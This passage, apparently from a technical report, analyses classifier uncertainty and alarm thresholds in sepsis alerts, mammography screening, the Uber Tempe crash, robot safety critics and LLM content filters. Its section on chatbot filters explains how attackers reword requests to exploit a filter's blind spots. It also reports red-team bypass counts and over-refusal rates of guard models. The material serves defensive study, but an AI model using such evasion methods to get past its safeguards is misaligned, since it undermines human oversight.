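2. A calculator applies Bayes' rule to sepsis and 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lungs. It multiplies how common each condition is by how often the condition produces each sign found, treating the signs as independent.
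3. The system raises an alarm if severe sepsis is among the five likeliest conditions and the language model found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The researchers tuned the calculator on patients from September 2023 and tested the system on those from October to December. They then ran it live for six weeks in 2024 without showing staff the alerts. They included only patients with at least one score above 0.5. About one in six of these patients had sepsis.

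| Patients | System | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| | With notes, sepsis only | 72.1% | 31.9% | 0.021 |
| | With notes, 19 conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| May–June 2024, live | COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| | With notes, sepsis only | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
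| | With notes, 19 conditions | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

The measures roughly agree here. False alarms fell by about three-quarters, correct alarms hardly changed, and the positive predictive value more than doubled. Performance held up in the live test, which matters because doctors' notes are often unfinished when the system uses them. But the test took place in the same two departments, and nobody acted on the alerts, so it doesn't show whether patients would benefit.

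The gain came from new information in the notes, which COMPOSER alone doesn't use. Recalculating its score could not have revealed what a doctor wrote about an X-ray. The score determined which notes went to the language model, limiting it to about ten calls a day.

Some of the new information probably came from the doctors' own suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) raises the same concern about the Epic model, whose developers may have unintentionally included data that reflect what doctors already suspect. An alarm based on such data can have a high positive predictive value without giving doctors any new information.

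In the 2025 results, COMPOSER alone had a positive predictive value of 55.4% among patients for whom doctors had already decided to order a blood culture and antibiotics. This was higher than the 52.9% that the full system achieved across all patients, which shows how informative the doctors' suspicion was. Reading the notes raised the figure for these suspected cases to 80.1%, with almost no loss of sensitivity, so the notes contained more information than the fact that a doctor was worried.

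The researchers' method of counting alarms also favours the new system. They counted a septic patient as correctly flagged if sepsis was among the five most likely conditions, but counted a non-septic patient as a false alarm only if sepsis ranked first. In use, a non-septic patient with sepsis ranked third could set off the alarm without being counted as a false alarm in the study. The simpler version considers only sepsis, so it appears to avoid this problem. Its rise from 22.6% to 31.9% may be a safer estimate of what the notes add.

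*Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* gives results for different upper limits on the range of scores that the language model checks. The last two columns convert them into numbers per 100 septic patients, with the usual costs of 90 and 10:

| Scores checked | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (COMPOSER alone, threshold 0.6) | 72.9% | 22.6% | 250 | 4,940 |
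| 0.5–0.6 | 82.5% | 24.9% | 249 | 4,060 |
| 0.5–0.65 | 78.4% | 30.6% | 178 | 3,720 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 73.9% | 38.4% | 119 | 3,530 |
| 0.5–0.75 | 72.1% | 52.9% | 64 | 3,150 |
| 0.5–0.8 | 65.1% | 64.5% | 36 | 3,500 |

With these costs, the range the researchers chose has the lowest total cost. With a wider range, the system avoids more false alarms but misses more septic patients, because it cancels some correct alarms based on the notes. The false alarm count in the second row is hard to believe. That system keeps every alarm above 0.6 and adds new ones between 0.5 and 0.6, so it should produce more false alarms than COMPOSER alone, but its count is no higher. The generous counting rule is a likely reason.

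Two doctors on the research team also reviewed 50 of the system's false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues conclude that most of these patients would have benefited from the alert. But suspicion doesn't prove infection, and a high share was to be expected because the system checks for suspected infection before it raises an alarm for a doubtful score.

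### Letting software decide the clear mammograms

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists holds a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A false alarm from one reader therefore takes some of the group's time but only sometimes leads to an unnecessary recall.

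Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated three ways of doing one radiologist's job. The radiologist could read all the examinations, or the software could classify them all using a single threshold, or the software could clear examinations with scores below one threshold, flag those above a higher one, and leave the rest to the radiologist.

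The researchers chose the thresholds on one set of mammograms and tested them on others from two new screening sites, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. The last two columns apply the results to 10,000 women, 60 of whom have a cancer that screening would find:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 52 | 656 |
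| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 51 | 865 |
| Software for clear cases, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% | 54 | 567 |

The software alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the radiologist, but the two combined did better than either alone. The combination's sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's, and its specificity was 1.0 point higher after rounding. The software correctly cleared 63% of examinations, so the radiologist also had far fewer to read.

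Other pairs of thresholds balanced sensitivity and specificity differently. One pair cleared 74% of examinations, with a sensitivity of 86.8% and a specificity of 95.9%. Another cleared 45%, with a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 92.6%. Per 10,000 women, the second pair would catch three more cancers and flag about 330 more healthy women. A screening programme would prefer it only if catching one more cancer justified sending about 110 extra cases to the consensus conference.

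The test included only cancers that screening had found, using two readers and a consensus conference. The radiologist's 87.2% is the share of those cancers that a single reader flagged. Cancers that both readers missed were not in the data, so the simulation can't show whether the software would have caught or cleared them. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept all the software's decisions on clear cases. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and helped collect and analyse the data.

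### Vara in use at twelve screening sites

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) later studied the software in real use in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. They analysed the examinations of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged examinations with low scores as "normal". For very high scores, its "safety net" gave a warning only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination and made the final decision in every case.

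The researchers counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance.

The unadjusted figures are much less favourable:

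| | AI group, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The researchers had to adjust the figures for what they call a reading behaviour bias. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the list of waiting examinations before opening one. Some read the tagged examinations with Vara's software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for studying suspicious images. As a result, examinations tagged normal made up 59.4% of the AI group and 53.3% of the control group, so the AI group contained a smaller share of women likely to have cancer.

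Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They estimated each examination's chance of ending up in the AI group from which radiologists read it and whether it had a "normal" tag. They then gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone into either group. For example, if 80% of similar examinations were in the AI group, each examination in that group would have a weight of 0.2, and each of the others a weight of 0.8.

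Adjusting for the tag alone should raise the AI group's recall rate, because its extra tagged examinations rarely led to recall, so the fall from 44.5 to 37.4 must come mostly from adjusting for the radiologists. Those who used the software most often probably recalled more women even without it. Several other ways of adjusting gave similar results. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a fake intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. These checks make the result more credible, but they can't replace random assignment.

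The safety-net figures depend less on the adjustment:

| Stage | Examinations in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Score high enough for a warning | 3,959 |
| Warning shown, because the radiologist had seen nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed their mind | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

About one in eleven warnings shown led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 between the groups. Eisemann and colleagues count them all as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have flagged some anyway. The radiologists rejected the warnings for another 1,156 women, and nobody yet knew how many of those women had cancer.

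The study also suggests what would happen if the "normal" tag were final. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women from the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, and found 20 cancers. Clearing all of these examinations automatically would have avoided 1,885 unnecessary recalls and missed 20 cancers, or one for every 94 recalls avoided. If a missed cancer is given a weight of 90 and an unnecessary recall a weight of 10, automatic clearing is clearly better. A screening programme that considers a missed cancer more than 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall should keep a person reading these examinations.

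The 20 cancers may understate how many the software missed. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged, almost twice the rate in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists in the AI group less careful, since they read tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for unclassified ones. But they recalled a slightly larger share of tagged women than radiologists in the control group did. The numbers of cancers are also small, and the groups were not randomly assigned.

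Detecting more cancers may not improve women's health. The increase of one detected cancer per 1,000 women included 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The other 0.4 were invasive cancers, an increase that could be due to chance. Researchers need several years of follow-up to learn whether women benefit, by checking whether fewer develop cancers between screening rounds. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, whose software the study tested.

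Eisemann and colleagues compare their results with earlier studies, including MASAI, which randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. MASAI's software used a risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. In early results from 2023, screening with AI found 20% more cancers (confidence interval 0% to 50%) and recalled 2.2% of women, compared with 2.0% without AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which software replaced one of the two readers, cancer detection rose by 4% and recalls fell by 4%. MASAI's random assignment removes the bias that arises when radiologists choose their own cases, but its main comparison was between a complete AI-supported process and ordinary screening.

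### Which comparisons isolate the effect of uncertainty

To measure what deferral adds, researchers need to keep the classifier the same and change only which cases it decides, as Leibig and colleagues did.

| Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|
| COMPOSER and a plain network | The check for unfamiliar patients, the weighting of old results, and the network's design and training |
| San Diego before and after | An alert instead of none, and the time of year |
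| COMPOSER with and without notes | The information used, the treatment of scores near the threshold, and how alarms were counted |
| Vara's software alone and for clear cases only | Who decided the doubtful cases |
| German sites with and without Vara | Tags and warnings instead of none, and which examinations radiologists chose to read with the software |

In Leibig and colleagues' simulation, adding a radiologist would improve on the software alone even if cases were referred at random. The combined sensitivity would then lie between the software's 84.6% and the radiologist's 87.2%, and the specificity between 91.3% and 93.4%. The actual results were higher, at 89.8% and 94.3%, so the score must have identified cases that the software could judge better than the radiologist.

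That score was still a point prediction. Leibig and colleagues call the software confident when its score is near 0 or 1, and COMPOSER-LLM similarly treats scores near its threshold as uncertain. Neither system averages over plausible models. COMPOSER's original check uses information beyond the score, but no one measured its effect separately. So none of these studies tests whether a predictive distribution would choose cases better than a single score. Researchers could test this by giving the same radiologists two equal-sized sets of mammograms, one chosen by a single network's score and the other by an ensemble's averaged probabilities.

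## Classifiers that trigger automatic action: vehicles, robots and AI content filters

A nurse can overrule a sepsis alert, and a radiologist can overrule a tag on a mammogram. But a self-driving car, a robot or a chatbot's filter acts directly on the classifier's output, and a human supervisor may notice a mistake too late to correct it. If such a system defers, its fallback must itself be safe, and waiting has drawbacks.

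Suppose a car's sensors report a possible obstacle, and one more second of data would settle whether it is real. Braking hard now costs 10 if nothing is there. Waiting costs nothing if the road is clear, but if the obstacle is real, the lost second adds a cost L because the car may no longer be able to stop. If p is the probability that the obstacle is real, waiting is better when Lp is less than 10(1 − p), which means when

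p < 10 / (10 + L).

For a distant obstacle with L = 5, the car should brake only if p is above 0.67. If L is 45, the threshold falls to 0.18. If waiting makes the crash certain, L is 90 and the threshold is the usual 0.1.

Slowing down gently while the sensors collect more data can be better than either. If this costs 1 in any case and cuts L from 45 to 20, its expected cost is 1 + 20p, so it is the best choice when p is between 0.04 and 0.30.

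### Discarding doubtful detections

Object detectors draw a box around each thing they find in an image and label it. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, tested whether uncertainty can be used to identify false detections, those with a wrong label or a badly placed box. They used three sets of driving images: KITTI, which is fairly clean; BDD100K, which has varied weather and light; and CODA, which contains unusual scenes.

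They thought it was too hard to say how bad each kind of error was, so they let the filter discard up to 5% of the correct detections and aimed to remove as many false ones as possible within that limit. The best combination of uncertainty measures removed about 72% of false detections on KITTI, 38% on BDD100K and 46% on CODA.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many false detections there were to begin with. These are approximate figures for every 1,000 correct detections:

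| Images | False detections | False ones removed | Correct ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 20 | 14 | 50 |
| BDD100K | 310 | 118 | 50 |

If a lost detection counts as 90 units of harm and a false one as 10, the filter adds 4,500 units in both cases and prevents only 140 in one and 1,180 in the other. This calculation overstates the harm, because a car processes many images a second and may find the object again in the next image. But the filter also failed a minimum requirement the researchers derived for it, which weights both errors equally. On KITTI, it met this requirement only under a very strict standard for box position.

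Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues point out that discarding detections can never reveal an object the detector missed. A car could use the same uncertainty more safely by keeping the uncertain detection and slowing down.

The researchers also found little use for model disagreement. Dropout sampling with ten runs took 190 milliseconds per image, compared with 35 for the ordinary detector. At 45 mph, a car travels about 3 metres in the extra time. When the researchers used a program to set the weight of each measure, disagreement about the box's position got almost none, even for the unusual scenes. The useful measures were the entropy of the class probabilities and an estimate of the noise in the box's position, both of which a detector can produce in a single run of 32 milliseconds. The researchers assume that most false detections came from noisy images, not from a lack of training data.

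### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the car's software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
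|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. The software therefore had no speed or direction for the object, although the sensors had been detecting the same woman for seconds as she walked across the road.

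Replacing each label with a set of probabilities would not have been enough. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that "other" objects would stay still, so none of the labels it assigned came with a path across the road. Averaging over models doesn't correct an assumption they all share. The software could have predicted a crossing from the woman's movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

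The changing labels still indicated uncertainty, and there was time to act on it. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 45 mph. Steady braking at 3 metres per second squared, less than half the software's braking limit, would have stopped it in about 67 metres.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the report doesn't specify how many followed needless braking.

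The delay effectively left the decision to the operator, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The car travelled another 19 metres during the one-second delay. Even then, the software did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would avoid the crash entirely. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

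Braking 1.2 seconds before impact could not have prevented the collision, but could have made it less severe. By a simple calculation, if the car had immediately braked up to its limit, with the braking force building as fast as Uber later allowed, it would have hit at roughly 23 mph, with about a third of the energy of the actual impact.

The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It criticised combining the delay with a decision not to brake when braking could only make a crash less severe. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, names the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's safety failings as contributing factors.

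Uber then removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften a crash, and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Uber also replayed the sensor data through newer software, which labelled the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version included other changes, so the replay doesn't show which changes mattered.

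### A robot that backs off when unsure

A robot arm can often stop or retreat with little downside, which makes a cautious fallback easier to justify. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tested such a fallback on robots that learn by trial and error. Before each movement, a network called a safety critic estimates the risk that the movement will lead to an accident, such as dropping a part or pressing too hard. If the risk is above a threshold, a separate program takes over and moves the robot to a safer position. People trained this program by steering the robot out of trouble 150 to 200 times per task.

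Their own critic is evidential, which means that a single run produces both a risk and a measure of how much evidence supports it. The network outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β. The squashing function turns m, the average score, into a risk, and the model uncertainty about that score is

β / [ν(α − 1)],

where ν measures the strength of the evidence, so doubling it halves the uncertainty. The robot retreats if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high.

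The researchers compared this with a critic that gives only a single risk, dropout sampling with ten runs, and an ensemble of five. The shifted tests changed such things as the camera angle, the position of the parts or the layout of the cables. Each cell shows the share of dangerous runs that the critic caught, then the share of safe runs with a false alarm:

| Test | Single risk | Dropout | Ensemble | Evidential |
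|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block, familiar | 77%, 7% | 74%, 10% | 86%, 5% | 92%, 6% |
| Removing a block, shifted | 61%, 29% | 54%, 16% | 63%, 15% | 73%, 12% |
| Placing a nut, familiar | 23%, 19% | 31%, 14% | 39%, 11% | 66%, 17% |
| Placing a nut, shifted | 38%, 41% | 55%, 46% | 34%, 15% | 48%, 17% |
| Inserting a USB plug, familiar | 58%, 19% | 67%, 21% | 82%, 25% | 82%, 14% |
| Inserting a USB plug, shifted | 51%, 35% | 40%, 23% | 43%, 15% | 57%, 9% |

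The first two tasks were simulated and the third used a real robot. All four critics got worse when conditions changed, mostly because they missed more dangerous runs. On the shifted USB task, the ensemble had a false alarm rate of 15%, compared with 35% for the single-risk critic, but it also caught fewer dangerous runs. With penalties of 90 for a missed dangerous run and 10 for a false alarm, the ensemble lowers the total penalty only if safe runs outnumber dangerous ones by more than about 3.6 to 1. Even the evidential critic missed 43% of dangerous runs on this task.

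The evidential critic also raised the alarm earliest on average. In USB runs, which lasted up to 12 seconds, it took 3.1 seconds, compared with 3.4 for the single-risk critic, 3.5 for dropout and 4.4 for the ensemble. Computing time explains almost none of the difference, since even the ensemble needed only 8 milliseconds per decision.

In a further test, a critic monitored the robots while they learned the tasks. With the evidential critic, the USB robot averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour session when set to retreat because of either risk or uncertainty, and 32 when set to retreat because of risk alone. With the single-risk critic, it averaged 35. The pattern was similar in the two simulated tasks, so the benefit came from acting on the uncertainty rather than from a better estimate of the risk. Shithil and Liu ran only three sessions per method on the real robot, and they did not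 try the ensemble in this test.

The comparison does not show whether a predictive distribution would have worked as well. The critic's stated risk is based only on the average score, so it ignores the uncertainty. Averaging the risks instead of the scores might have triggered many of the same retreats without a second threshold.

Some changes in conditions are too gradual to detect from any single movement. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, train a network to predict which of two recordings is newer. If nothing has changed, its predictions can only be right half the time on average. A running total starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.46 after each correct prediction and by 0.54 after each wrong one. Without a shift, the expected total stays at 1, and an alert set to go off at 100 is guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of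 ever raising a false alarm. But even if every prediction is right, the total takes 13 recordings to reach 100, so the method can alert engineers to a camera that is wearing out but is too slow to trigger a robot's stop. Luo and colleagues say it isn't meant to trigger an intervention after one sudden event.

### Confidence and false refusals in language-model filters

Companies that run chatbots often use a second model, called a guard, to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Most guards are language models, and they tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that several popular guards made most of their classifications with 90% to 100% confidence. Even the two better-calibrated guards had an average calibration error above 10%.

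In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) say they think this is because guards learn to react to a few telling words. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, instead compares estimates of how likely the whole text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe. Its average calibration error was 0.09, compared with 0.14 for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest conventional guards.

They also tested guards on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The last column shows the F1 score on six other test sets, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 100:

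| Guard | Harmless requests flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2% | 36 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 78 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 12% | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 20% | 83 |
| WildGuard | 23% | 85 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72% | 70 |

The guards that flagged the fewest harmless requests scored worse on other measures. The harmless requests in the test were chosen to be difficult, so guards would flag a much smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary use.

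LLaDA-Guard calculates its probabilities as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common. If only one text in 1,000 were unsafe, the correction used in the outbreak example would reduce a stated probability of 90% to about 0.9%. A true probability of 10% would require a stated probability of about 99%.

The same issue affects the choice of threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports on a small guard model tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Lowering its threshold from 0.37 to 0.15 raised sensitivity from 85% to 100%, but judging from the accuracy figures, false alarms rose from 25% to 83% of harmless requests. If each missed harmful request has a weight of 90 and each false alarm a weight of 10, the lower threshold halves the weighted total of errors on this test set, but would triple it if only 1% of requests were harmful.

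### Cheap checks first

A content filter can usually spend an extra second on a doubtful request, so it can pass the request to a slower, better model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The first check is a weighted sum of the chatbot's own internal signals, which takes almost no computation. If the result is above a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the final score combines the results of both checks.

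In a month of real traffic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first check sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing that a single large classifier would use to read everything. The first check can raise many false alarms because each one only uses some extra computing, but nothing corrects its misses.

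The researchers compare the 0.05% with 0.38%, the rate originally reported for an earlier system. The earlier system refused only 0.073% in their own comparison, and two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the new one, at 0.036% and 0.038%. A refusal rate also includes both correct and mistaken refusals. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 refusals in a million exchanges would be mistakes.

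Other designs pass on only cases with intermediate scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of filters for Google's models, a check that takes little compute uses two thresholds to decide which cases go to a language model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) adds computation only while the probability of harm stays between τ and 1 − τ. A band centred on 0.5 is suitable when false alarms and misses are equally harmful, but it should move when one is worse, as with the deferral thresholds for sepsis. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives an example with a decision threshold of 0.15. Passing on everything within 0.05 of that threshold sends only borderline cases, from 0.10 to 0.20, for extra checks. Widening the margin to 0.15 sends everything from 0 to 0.30, and the extra checks then take up most of the running time.

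Overconfidence undermines these designs because a confident mistake never reaches the second check. The intensive-care models that confidently ruled out rare conditions made this kind of mistake. *UniGuard* (2026) warns that a guard can look accurate because it decides only a few easy cases and passes on the rest. The study therefore tuned each guard's threshold so that the guard decided at least 80% of the cases in a trial set.

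### When someone chooses the inputs

All the probabilities so far describe inputs that aren't selected to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, such as patients' blood results. But people who want a harmful answer from a chatbot can keep rewording a request until the filter lets it through.

Low stated uncertainty does not prove that a request is safe, even when a filter is perfectly calibrated on ordinary traffic. If the filter gives 1,000 ordinary requests a 1% probability of harm, about ten of them are harmful. Someone who finds out what those ten have in common can send only requests of that kind. All of these requests will be harmful, but the filter will still give each one a 1% probability of harm and pass none of them on for a second check.

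Averaging over models helps only if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the check on internal signals and the separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason for combining them. But a determined person can look for inputs that both get wrong. The guarantees behind prediction sets and shift detection don't help much against such an attacker either. The guarantee for prediction sets depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones, and shift detection needs a run of unusual cases, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

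Developers therefore also measure how much effort it takes to get past a filter. Cunningham and colleagues had people try, and they found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and one in about 198,000 attempts on the new one. Such counts depend on who is trying. For one intermediate version, testers in the programme found no single method that worked on all the test questions, but experts outside it did. The researchers write that no defence is perfectly robust.

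## How people respond to alarms that state their uncertainty

A better probability helps only if the person who receives the alarm uses it. People who hear many false alarms may respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. People may also trust the system too much when it is silent. Psychologists call the response to an alarm compliance and the response to silence reliance, and measure them separately.

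### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), students ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a checkpoint, where a light turned red if an automatic check found a fault and green if it didn't. The students had five seconds to send a container back, and they also had to do sums to order supplies. The check caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the positive predictive value from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty. The students practised first and then learned the exact figures. They earned two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

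The first of four experiments involved 56 students. Those whose alarms were correct 10% of the time eventually responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were correct 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were correct, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to almost all.

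Ignoring these alarms was often sensible. Both kinds of error carried the same penalty, so responding was worthwhile only if the alarm was more likely right than wrong, and students who ignored alarms had more time for their orders. If the penalty were 90 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, ignoring an alarm that is 30% likely to be correct would have an expected penalty of 27, compared with 7 for responding. The experiment doesn't show whether people would still ignore such alarms if a miss were that much worse than a false alarm.

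Reliance instead followed the share of green lights that were correct. The students whose alarms were 90% false had the most accurate green lights, at 98% correct, and they left those containers alone. False alarms had not made them distrust the green lights, although Manzey and colleagues note that in some other experiments false alarms weakened trust in both the alarms and their absence. Students also left green containers alone when about 14% of them were faulty. That was the right choice in this game, but a hospital with an alarm threshold of 10% would want someone to check a case with a 14% risk.

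Response times can change too. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct, but much more slowly when only 25% were. Many of the sepsis alarms described earlier are correct less than 25% of the time.

In the second experiment, students could check a container before deciding, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This held even when checking took more effort, but a heavier workload changed the effect. Hospital staff can usually check too, which may explain why they respond to less reliable alarms than the students did. Nurses in San Diego said they would call a doctor after more than half of COMPOSER's alerts, and German radiologists changed their minds after nearly half of Vara's warnings, although most of these alerts and warnings were probably false.

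### Warnings in several grades

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms, which show the operator how likely a real event is. In their experiment, people performed a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a signal. Graded alarms helped them divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load. But the experiment had only four participants, and the benefit appeared only when the workload was high.

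The Berlin laboratory that ran the plant experiments later tested the idea on 60 people. One version of the plant had only red and green lights. The other kept red for the likeliest faults and used amber for the remaining alerts. Both versions gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. Wrong decisions lost two points, whichever kind they were. Half the participants could check a container first, and half could not:

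| Light | Alerts per 100 containers | Acted on, no check available | Acted on without checking, check available | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, two-light version | 68 | 67% | 1% | 92% |
| Red, three-light version | 16 | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Amber, three-light version | 52 | 31% | 1% | 92% |

When people couldn't check, those with three lights made fewer wrong decisions. When they could check, both groups made equally few errors, but people with three lights completed more orders because they spent less time checking.

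The drop in errors may have been mostly a drop in needless repairs. Suppose 29 of the 68 alerts were correct, including 14 of the 16 red ones in the three-light version, and that people could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour. The response rates then imply the following results per 100 containers, 30 of them faulty:

| | Good containers repaired | Faulty containers missed | Cost at 90 and 10 |
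|---|---|---|---|
| Two lights | 26 | 11 | 1,210 |
| Three lights | 13 | 11 | 1,170 |
| Responding to every alert | 39 | 1 | 480 |

By this estimate, the amber light halved needless repairs but saved almost no faulty containers. A hospital concerned mainly with missed events would gain little, because people ignored most amber warnings and about half of the true alerts were amber.

A follow-up with 59 students compared four systems, again with 30% of containers faulty and equal penalties for both types of error. The students could not check the containers.

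| System | Share of alerts that were correct | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Two lights, low threshold | 43% | Responded to some |
| Three lights | 29% amber, 88% red | Some amber, nearly all red |
| Four lights | 18%, 50% and 88% | Ignored most of the lowest grade, responded to nearly all red |
| Two lights, high threshold | 69% | Responded to nearly all |

The students with the high threshold missed the fewest faulty containers and were best at telling faulty from good. This surprised the researchers, because the high-threshold system missed seven or eight of the 30 faulty containers, while the low-threshold system missed about one. The students compensated by acting on every alarm. Students with four lights told faulty from good containers better than those with the low threshold, but students with three lights did not reliably do so, so the follow-up only partly replicated the earlier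 benefit. An aviation experiment by Wickens and Colcombe also found no benefit from graded warnings, but its grades reflected the distance between aircraft, not the likelihood of a real conflict.

The penalties favoured the high threshold, because when a miss and a false alarm carry the same penalty, people should ignore a warning that is only 18% likely to be correct. Ten of the 14 students with four lights ignored most such warnings. With penalties of 90 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, they would be right to act on every one. Grading warnings may therefore teach people to dismiss the lowest grade even in settings where they should respond to it.

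### Road salt and freezing nights

Weather experiments give people different costs for false alarms and missed events, which makes them closer to medical alarms. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked 304 students to manage a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter days. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and not salting brought a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was worthwhile, then, when the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. Students who ended the game with enough money received a few real dollars.

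Every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw only this forecast. A second group also saw a recommendation on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold. A third also saw the probability of freezing, and a fourth saw that probability as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The forecasts were fairly accurate for half of the game, and the typical error was twice as large in the other half.

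These are the results for the 150 students who saw the better forecasts first. The avoidable cost is the expected cost of their choices minus that of the best possible choices. The last two columns come from days with the better forecasts and a risk close to the threshold:

| Forecast | Avoidable cost per day | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Days at 10–16% risk salted needlessly | Days at 17–23% risk left unsalted |
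|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $293 | 2.2 | 22% | 51% |
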